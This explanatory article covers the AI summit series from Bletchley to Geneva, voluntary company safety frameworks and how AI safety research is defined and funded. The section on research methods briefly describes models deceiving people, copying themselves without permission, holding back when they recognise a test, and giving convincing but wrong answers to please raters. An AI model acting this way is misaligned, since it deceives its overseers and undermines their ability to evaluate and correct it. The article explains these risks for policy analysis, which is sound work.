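# AI summits and the international funding of AI safety research

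## What are the AI summits, and what is AI safety research?

The AI summits are international meetings at which government leaders and ministers discuss artificial intelligence with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The British government started the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted since. The summits initially focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the harm such systems might do. Later hosts broadened the agenda considerably. Digital Watch's early 2026 overview, *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*, lists the themes as existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and societal impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi.

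Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host another in 2028, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Place | Official name | Host's theme | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Safety of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration |
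| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris, France | AI Action Summit | Innovation, economic opportunity and the public interest | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi, India | AI Impact Summit | Development, inclusion and wide access to AI | AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi |
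| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva, Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | None yet |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Open | Open | None yet |

The New Delhi dates cover the whole summit week; the declaration itself carries the dates 18 and 19 February.

### How a summit works

No treaty created the summit series, and no rule decides who hosts. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford policy memo, describes the choice of host as ad hoc. In practice, a government volunteers and the others accept. Switzerland's cabinet, the Federal Council, confirmed its interest in hosting in *AI Summit 2027* (2026), three weeks before the New Delhi summit. It left the final decision to that meeting, where the Swiss president announced that Switzerland would host. Co-chairing provides a little continuity. Britain co-chaired Seoul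 after hosting Bletchley, and India co-chaired Paris a year before its own summit. The United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, will co-chair Geneva, according to *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper Aletihad.

The host also decides what the meeting is about. The British government published five objectives for the Bletchley summit on 4 September 2023, two months ahead, and then brought together about 150 people to discuss them, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). France gave its summit a new name and a wider subject, a change that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh criticises in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025). The Swiss cabinet set the direction for the Geneva summit in August 2026 and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to carry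 it out.

Most of the drafting happens before any leader arrives. Each head of government has a personal representative, called a sherpa, who negotiates on the leader's behalf. On 10 February 2026, nine days before the date on the finished text, the Council of the European Union circulated a revised *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) to officials from the member states. Apart from small corrections and blanks for the countries' names, it was the same text that countries went on to endorse. The Council circulated its copy of the Paris text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), three days before that summit opened, with "XX" still in place of the number of countries. A government that dislikes the final text can decline to endorse it, as the United States and Britain did in Paris.

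The summit declarations are not binding, and their wording reflects this. Governments "resolve to support" a network of scientific research in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024, Australian Government copy), they express a "shared intent to take steps". In the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026, Embassy of India in Belgrade copy), they mostly "take note of" platforms and principles, many of which the declaration labels voluntary or non-binding.

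Companies also make voluntary pledges at the summits. At Bletchley, the firms present agreed to support independent testing of their next models. At Seoul, a larger group promised to write and follow safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out how it will keep the risks of its frontier systems tolerable. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI among them. The British government was still adding signatories in February 2025, according to the update history of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The two pledges at New Delhi had a different subject, and one committed companies to producing evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to the Global Government Forum in *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth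 and good' endorsed at global summit*.

The summit series has no budget. The host pays for the event, sometimes with help from sponsors, and none of this money funds research. The amounts are similar to those for a large conference. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs.

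The summits also have no permanent secretariat to organise work between meetings, keep records and check whether promises were kept. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in an update of *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, found in July 2026 that the series still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, and they think this limits its long-term effect on policy. In the original memo, though, Velasco and colleagues credit this informality with getting presidents and prime ministers interested, since each could shape a summit to suit national priorities. They also credit the first two summits with prompting companies to commit to safety frameworks and governments to set up safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop that led to the memo, so this is a fairly sympathetic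 account.

### What AI safety research is

AI safety research is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of a system. The governments at Bletchley similarly saw substantial risks in "intentional misuse" and in unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

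Safety methodology research is the part of this field that develops general methods for aligning, testing, interpreting and monitoring AI systems. Applying a finished method to one product is closer to quality control. The distinction matters for funding because a company has an obvious reason to pay for checks on its own product, but a weaker reason to pay for techniques that every competitor can copy.

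One is testing a model for dangerous abilities. Ministers in Seoul wanted to measure what a model could do "in context and without appropriate mitigations", meaning how much damage it could enable if its safeguards failed. They were particularly worried that a model might help with chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. In a simple experiment on the first worry, researchers give one group of volunteers access to the model and another only a search engine, set both the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and compare how far they get. Interpreting the result is harder, because a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers prompted it badly, or that the model recognised the test and held back. Methodology research includes working out how to tell these explanations apart,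 but not running an established test on a new model.

A second kind, interpretability, tries to understand a model's internal workings. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs are good, so engineers do not write the rules it follows, and the numbers are not labelled. Researchers therefore record the activity inside the network as it processes text and look for patterns that accompany a concept, such as a statement being false. Because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it, they then strengthen or suppress the pattern and check whether the output changes as they predicted. If these methods were reliable, they might reveal that a model was working towards something its answers did not mention.

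Another area of research is alignment, which means training a model to follow people's intentions. In one common technique, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training pushes the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. But people's approval is an imperfect measure of what they want. A model can learn to give answers that sound right but are wrong, and this problem grows when the work is too long or difficult for the people rating it to check. Much alignment research aims to find training signals that remain reliable in those cases.

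Spending on alignment is also hard to measure. The same training that makes a chatbot follow instructions makes it worth paying for, so a company could reasonably count a large share of its ordinary product development as safety spending, while another company doing identical work might count none of it.

### Narrow and broad definitions

People can disagree about which harms AI safety research should cover. On a narrow definition, it deals with catastrophic risks from mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over very capable systems. A broad definition adds fairness, privacy, transparency and the robustness of everyday systems (whether they keep working when conditions change or someone tries to fool them). The Bletchley Declaration covers both, with one paragraph that lists human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection, and another that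 discusses "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. The participants did not settle which set of risks should come first. The UK Government recorded a range of views on this, along with the point that work on one set does not exclude work on the other.

A study of whether a hiring program marks down women's applications is safety research under the broad definition, but valuable work in another field under the narrow one. The same is true of a technique that stops a hospital's model from leaking patient records. Research on whether a chatbot will explain how to culture a pathogen counts under both definitions. In robustness research, keeping a camera system accurate in fog counts only under the broad definition, while stopping users from bypassing a frontier model's safeguards through conversation counts under both. The ministers in Seoul listed resistance to such attacks among their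 criteria for judging frontier risk.

Spending totals can differ greatly depending on whether AI safety research is defined broadly or narrowly. Suppose a ministry spends 100 million on what it calls safe and trustworthy AI, of which 80 million goes to fairness, privacy and reliable industrial systems and 20 million to dangerous abilities and loss of control. It could honestly report spending 100 million on AI safety research under the broad definition or 20 million under the narrow one. A single institution can also cover both kinds of work. When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, the stated remit ran from bias and misinformation to loss of control, so the institute's whole budget is not a clean measure of spending on catastrophic risk. The narrow count is the relevant one for judging whether the world spends enough on preventing catastrophe, because a broad count will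 make the effort look bigger than it is.

### From agreeing on risks to paying for research

Summit texts often mention research, and these mentions are easy to overinterpret. Governments can do four separate things, and doing one does not commit them to the next.

Summit participants can agree on a common account of AI's risks and how strong the evidence for them is. Participants at the Bletchley summit did this in their declaration, and they also backed an international scientific report to keep the account up to date.

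At AI summits, governments can set research priorities by deciding which open questions matter most and in what order scientists should tackle them. Governments that agree on the risks may still disagree on priorities. For example, two governments may both fear AI-assisted bioweapons, while one wants better tests and the other wants better safeguards. In a statement annexed to the Seoul Declaration, leaders said that they intended to "define priorities", but they did not list any.

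Governments can use the summits to coordinate research, so that laboratories in different countries share data, use compatible tests and avoid duplicating work. The Seoul texts discuss this more than any other research topic. They mention exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and building a network among partners. Each country can do all of this on its own budget, but a country with no budget for safety research has little to coordinate.

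Summits can also produce funding. At Bletchley, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million collaboration, but it was a development initiative to support responsible AI in Africa. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts specify an amount for safety research.

Three more terms come up whenever people discuss who should pay. A public good, in the economist's sense, is something that others can use without paying and without using it up. A published method for testing models fits well: if a laboratory in Seoul develops one, a laboratory in Toronto can run it for free, and Seoul has no less of it afterwards. Each country therefore has some reason to wait for another to pay. Safety research that a company keeps to itself is not a public good in this sense, however much good it does. (The Bletchley Declaration also contains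 the phrase "the public good", but there it has its everyday meaning of the general welfare.)

A pooled fund combines research money from several governments, companies or foundations and uses one process to choose projects. Safety grants that five countries announce on the same day are not pooled if each country chooses its own recipients, although the countries have coordinated their publicity and perhaps their research.

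A standing programme is a research programme with its own long-term budget, permanent staff and agreed rules, so its work does not depend on who hosts the next summit. CERN, which its member states fund jointly, is an example from physics. Joint funding is not always permanent, since several governments can pool money for a single round of grants. One government can also run a standing programme alone and publish the results for everybody.

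## What did the Bletchley and Seoul summits do about safety?

### Bletchley

At Bletchley, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They reasoned that nobody fully understood what the most capable models could do, so their behaviour was hard to predict. In the Bletchley Declaration, they planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and then write their own policies, which could differ between countries. They also told developers of unusually powerful systems that they had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

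The UK Government published the Bletchley Declaration with a list of the countries represented, but no country signed it. The list includes Brazil, India, Kenya, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Getting both the United States and China onto the list was an achievement, made easier because the declaration required no specific action from either.

Governments and companies reached a more practical agreement on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and a group of developers that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. China was not among them. The participants agreed that new models should be tested for harmful capabilities before and after release, and governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders did some of this testing. Governments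 also planned to share results with other countries where the model would be released. Britain contributed its new AI Safety Institute, whose immediate task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024.

The companies' promise to support this testing included no date for giving testers access and no penalty for refusing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to give the British institute access to their systems before release had not yet done so.

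In its summary as chair of the Bletchley summit, the UK Government recorded proposals to turn the voluntary commitments into law, to presume that a model is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise, and to let governments test models while companies are still training them. Participants agreed to return to these ideas in Seoul and Paris, but none of them became a commitment at Seoul.

### Seoul

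The Seoul summit produced three government texts, and not every participant endorsed all three. The leaders met online on 21 May 2024 and adopted the Seoul Declaration, which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals and supports efforts to create or expand safety institutes and research programmes. Ten countries and the EU endorsed it, the same group that had made the testing agreement at Bletchley.

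The same leaders annexed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which lists steps they might take together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring accidents and setting up shared technical resources. The list begins with the words "these steps may include", so it does not commit them to any particular step. But the leaders also expressed an ambition to build an international network, which became the Network of safety institutes later that year.

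Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement the next day. Seventeen of them had not joined the leaders' declaration, including the later summit hosts India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Mexico and New Zealand were new since the Bletchley list, and Brazil, China and Ireland were missing.

The most important absence is China's, whose government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but no text from Seoul. Chinese officials, academics and companies did join the safety discussions in Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The leaders' text includes a promise to promote "democratic values", which may have made it awkward for Beijing to endorse, but the ministerial statement has no such phrase.

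The most ambitious part of the ministerial statement concerned risk thresholds. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define the point at which a frontier model's risks become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit in February 2025. Shared thresholds would have let governments compare companies against one standard. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research, describes existing thresholds as fragmented and set ad hoc by companies with little justification. Companies do not seem to be using any thresholds that came out of the ministers' plan.

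### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies made the pledge that people most often associate with Seoul. Besides the large American developers, they included Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China, Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The full text, which the UK Government and South Korea announced, has eight clauses:

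- **Clause I, assessment.** A company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **Clause II, thresholds.** It decides which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, explains how it chose these thresholds, and monitors how close its models are to them. It takes advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate.
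- **Clause III, safeguards.** It sets out how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
- **Clause IV, crossing a threshold.** It decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below it. If no safeguards can achieve this, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
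- **Clause V, improvement.** It keeps investing in its ability to do all of this.
- **Clause VI, responsibility.** It gives named roles and sufficient resources to the work.
- **Clause VII, publication.** It tells the public how it is carrying out the commitments, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government.
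- **Clause VIII, outsiders.** It explains what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in checking its work.

OpenAI's framework, for example, ties the safeguards it requires to a model's capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, quotes the framework's two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice enough help to create a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. It reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

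The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own model has crossed them. A company that set very high thresholds could comply fully and never have to stop. The text does require thresholds to be defined so that a breach can be assessed, which should have ruled out the vaguest wording.

### Which companies kept the promise

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework. Ten of them were among the first sixteen to sign: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, were among the four that signed later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that have published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs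 on devices. The eight companies that fell short include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, but also companies from four other countries.

Fewer companies met the deadline. In March 2025, a few weeks after it passed, METR already counted the same twelve companies, but xAI had published only a draft. So at most nine of the first sixteen signatories had a finished framework when the Paris summit opened.

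The deadline probably had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, but over half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the scientific review that governments backed at Bletchley. METR's list was complete by March, and METR found no new frameworks between then and December, so most of the companies that published in 2025 must have done so within weeks of the summit.

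The latest independent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), dates from July 2026 and covers nine leading developers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, had seven outside experts do the grading. Two of the companies it lists as having no framework, Mistral and Z.ai, had signed the commitments. (In a November 2025 table, the institute had counted a Z.ai framework as published, but METR never listed one.) Alibaba and DeepSeek also have no framework, but they never promised one. For framework quality, Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and Mistral received an F.

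In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because these industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the gap is not due to missing science. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only what companies had written down, which could be better or worse than what they do.

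METR's December 2025 comparison is the most useful evidence on the promise to stop. Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting its development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By that count, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had put all of clause IV into their own rules.

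### What companies have since weakened

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that four of those six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

Anthropic made the clearest change in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of the frameworks, with a third version. Earlier versions contained commitments that bound Anthropic whatever other companies did. In the new version, the commitment to consider pausing development became one of several recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following them on its own.

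There is a serious argument for this. Anthropic, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, describes safety as "a collective action problem" because the total risk depends on what several companies do. If one developer stops and the rest continue, the dangerous capability still arrives, perhaps slightly later and from a less careful company. A promise to stop alone could then require a large sacrifice and protect few people.

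But all of this was already true in May 2024, and clause IV contains no exception for what competitors do. The signatories allowed themselves to change their approach if they gave public reasons. That probably covers new tests or thresholds, but if it also let them abandon the promise to stop, very little of that promise would remain. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure their own risk against their competitors', standards across the industry can fall together without any company appearing to break its rules.

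Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a pause under some conditions. The Future of Life Institute notes that this would require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Nobody has settled what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it ended.

### The critics and the organisers' reply

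Fortune (2024) pointed out that the Seoul pledge had no legal force, set no specific thresholds and did not apply to companies that had stayed away. It also reported that critics had called Bletchley "worthy but toothless". The British technology department told Computer Weekly that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

Supporters of the pledge gave a better answer when they said it would prepare the way for law. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said it would "obviously" need other regulatory measures too. This has partly happened. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California's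 law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them some reason to promise less in them.

Companies continue to make voluntary pledges outside the summits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six American developers signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls in September 2026. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several companies agreed in December to ten principles that came out of a meeting with King Charles III.

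Critics also thought that the Bletchley guest list was too narrow and gave too much prominence to the companies under discussion. The organisers replied that they had held wider meetings beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy, and stressed that the participating countries came from every part of the world. That answer is fair for the declaration but weaker for the testing agreement, which did not include China, India or any African country.

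Critics of the focus on speculative risks complained that talk of catastrophe would distract governments from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and false information. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that governments should work on both, and the UK Government's record of the summit includes calls to tackle present harms with the same energy. At least one frontier risk has since become much less speculative. Governments at Bletchley had singled out cybersecurity, and by mid-2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. These results make the summit's focus on frontier risks look reasonable, though they don't settle whether governments neglected present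 harms.

### Did either summit fund research?

No text from either summit names a sum for safety research, but some come closer to a funding promise than others.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Closest thing to a funding promise |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Governments "resolve to support" a research network |
| Bletchley testing statement | Ten countries, the EU and AI companies | Governments plan to invest in testing and safety research, "depending on their circumstances" |
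| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | Ten countries and the EU | Support for research programmes, and possibly shared technical resources |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | None for safety; a role for governments in financing "AI innovation" |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Companies will "continually invest" in managing the risks of their own systems |

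The testing statement came closest to a funding commitment, since governments at least wrote about investing. But a country could decide that its circumstances allowed no investment and still comply with the agreement. In the Australian Government's copy of the ministerial statement, the only mention of financial investment is under the heading of innovation. The companies' promise in clause V is about their own risk management, and a company could keep it without publishing any methods that others could use.

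The summits set up no system for tracking funding either. The leaders at Seoul said they intended to "report progress" on safety science, but not to whom or by when, and no text made anyone responsible for recording what each country spent. Some governments did choose to provide money. Britain paid for its own institute, and the research grants that *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) counts among the summit's results were a British programme, which no other participant had to match.

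## How has safety fared at Paris and New Delhi, and what is planned for Geneva?

The ministers in Seoul had expected their proposals for shared risk thresholds and the final version of the international scientific report to be ready in time for Paris. The report came out on schedule. But the joint statement that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed in Paris in February 2025 contained no mention of the report or the thresholds.

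### Paris

The Paris statement is mainly about access, jobs, energy and development. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published lists six priorities, one of which mentions safety, in a promise to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The fullest passage on safety is a short paragraph in which the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks AI poses to "information integrity" (roughly, false and misleading content). They did not mention frontier AI, weapons or loss of control. Almost nothing in the statement counts as AI safety research under the narrow definition.

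Some safety work did happen around the edges of the summit. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, introduced a system through which AI developers report how they manage risks, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). A group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes as a highly visible event. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.)

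The United States and Britain both declined to endorse the statement, apparently for opposite reasons. The American government never set out its reasons, as the Law Gazette noted, but it probably thought the statement leaned too far towards regulation. Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions reports that American officials objected to the wording, including references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), the Vice President told delegates that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He also complained about foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

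A British spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later, Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated this almost word for word in a letter to another member of the House of Lords, and added that Britain had agreed with much of the text. At the summit, Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

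The British complaint has some merit. A note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), another copy of the statement, limits the statement to civil uses of AI, which excludes military systems. But according to the note, earlier summits had the same limit, and governments at Bletchley still discussed cyberattacks and biotechnology. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which was consistent with its interest in security.

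Some doubted the explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. A trade group welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington's lead.

### Current AI

At the Paris summit, nine governments (Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia) founded a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator. This became Current AI, a foundation that started with pledges of about $400 million from governments, philanthropies and companies.

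The money is for AI that serves the public and that no single company controls. The statement lists the foundation's fields as data, model development, openness and transparency, audit, computing power, talent, financing and collaboration. Audit, in which outsiders check how a system behaves, is the closest of these to safety research, and work on openness could help independent researchers study models. But the statement doesn't reserve any money for safety. Some of Current AI's spending may count as safety research under the broad definition, but the amount is probably close to zero under the narrow one, and it would be a mistake to add the $400 million to a total for safety research.

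Even the sum for public-interest AI was small next to the commercial announcements. An article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) reports that France alone presented a €109 billion investment commitment in Paris, and describes the summit as a contest over who could fund computing power.

### What the New Delhi declaration contains

Accounts of the New Delhi declaration differ on how it treats safety. CEPA reports that it never uses the words "risk" or "safety". A story by the news agency AFP, published in Khaleej Times as *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), describes a "cautious tone on AI safety risks", from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens.

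CEPA is right about the wording. The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, does not contain the words "safety", "safe", "risk" or "frontier". It doesn't mention misinformation, surveillance or pathogens either, so those examples must come from AFP or from discussions at the summit. The caution that AFP noticed is in a short section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", where governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation.

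One phrase in that section closely resembles one from Bletchley. In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The new wording doesn't mention risks and is much less urgent. "Security" is also a narrower word, since in ordinary technical use it means protecting a system from attackers. It covers someone stealing a model or tricking it into misbehaving, but not obviously a model that causes harm without an attacker, which is what people fear when they talk about loss of control.

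The missing words were already absent from the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February, so leaders did not cut them in last-minute bargaining. That draft was marked "revised", though, and an earlier version may have included them.

Safety was more prominent in the material around the declaration than in the declaration itself. The declaration recognises a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices. The OECD ran a session on the Commons in New Delhi with Mozilla, Mistral, the British AI Security Institute and others. It says the organisers asked developers for open-source tools to "assess, measure, and monitor AI safety, security, and trustworthiness". The OECD also calls the relevant summit theme "Safe and Trusted AI", although the declaration's heading uses "Secure" instead of "Safe".

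The commons is useful, but it is mostly about safety in the broad sense. The OECD's examples of unsafe behaviour are biased medical advice, inappropriate content and invented legal precedents. Free testing tools could help a regulator in a country that can't afford to build its own. They would be less useful for testing whether a new frontier model could help to make a biological weapon, because that requires specialist knowledge and often special access to the model.

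### What companies promised in New Delhi

The companies' pledges are called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the participants, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

Besides promising to publish anonymised data on how people use AI at work, the companies agreed to strengthen the testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the aim is to make frontier models more reliable outside English-speaking markets. This could improve safety, because safeguards trained and tested mainly in English can fail in other languages. But a company could keep the promise without testing its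 safeguards, by checking only whether its model translates well or gives correct answers in a language such as Tamil.

IAPS calls the New Delhi commitments a retreat from Seoul, where companies had promised to stop if they could not keep a model's risks tolerable. The new commitments are weaker in content, but they did not cancel the Seoul pledges, which IAPS says have had limited practical effect. Perhaps the greater loss is a missed opportunity, since neither the New Delhi declaration nor the new commitments pressed the companies that had never published a safety framework.

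The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for binding rules, thought any commitments at all were a good sign. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less pleased. He told Nolan that people had discussed risks ranging from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

### Who endorsed the declaration

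News reports put the number of endorsements at 86 to 91, probably because governments kept joining. The list from the Embassy of India in Belgrade has 89 names. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has those and three more, Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Its 92 names are 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. China, Russia, Britain and the United States are on it. Of the 28 countries that originally agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

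On Friday 20 February, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States was nevertheless among the supporters of the declaration India published the next day.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that American support showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Brookings is more hopeful, and suggests that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation even though it rejects binding rules and new international bodies.

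A comparison of the Paris and New Delhi texts suggests that the American government didn't have to change its mind to sign the second. The Paris statement uses the word "governance" five times and includes a commitment to start two United Nations processes, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The New Delhi declaration uses "voluntary" ten times but never uses "governance", nor does it use "sustainable" or "inclusive", the words to which American officials had reportedly objected. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the omission of the two United Nations processes as "particularly striking", given that the Global Dialogue was due to meet five months later. The omission may well have been a reason for the American government to sign.

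Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its earlier position. In Paris, it had wanted more clarity on global governance and more about national security. The New Delhi declaration has nothing on the first and only vague language on the second. The government may have decided that it would lose too much influence by staying out twice. Britain also made the same choice as the United States both times, which fits the suspicion, denied by Downing Street, that it was following the United States, but does not prove it.

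### Counting the words

Counting safety terms in the four main declarations is a simple check on how far the summits' focus has moved. The counts below leave out titles, lists of countries and the annex to the Seoul Declaration, and "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based".

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| "safe" | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
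| "risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "frontier" | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
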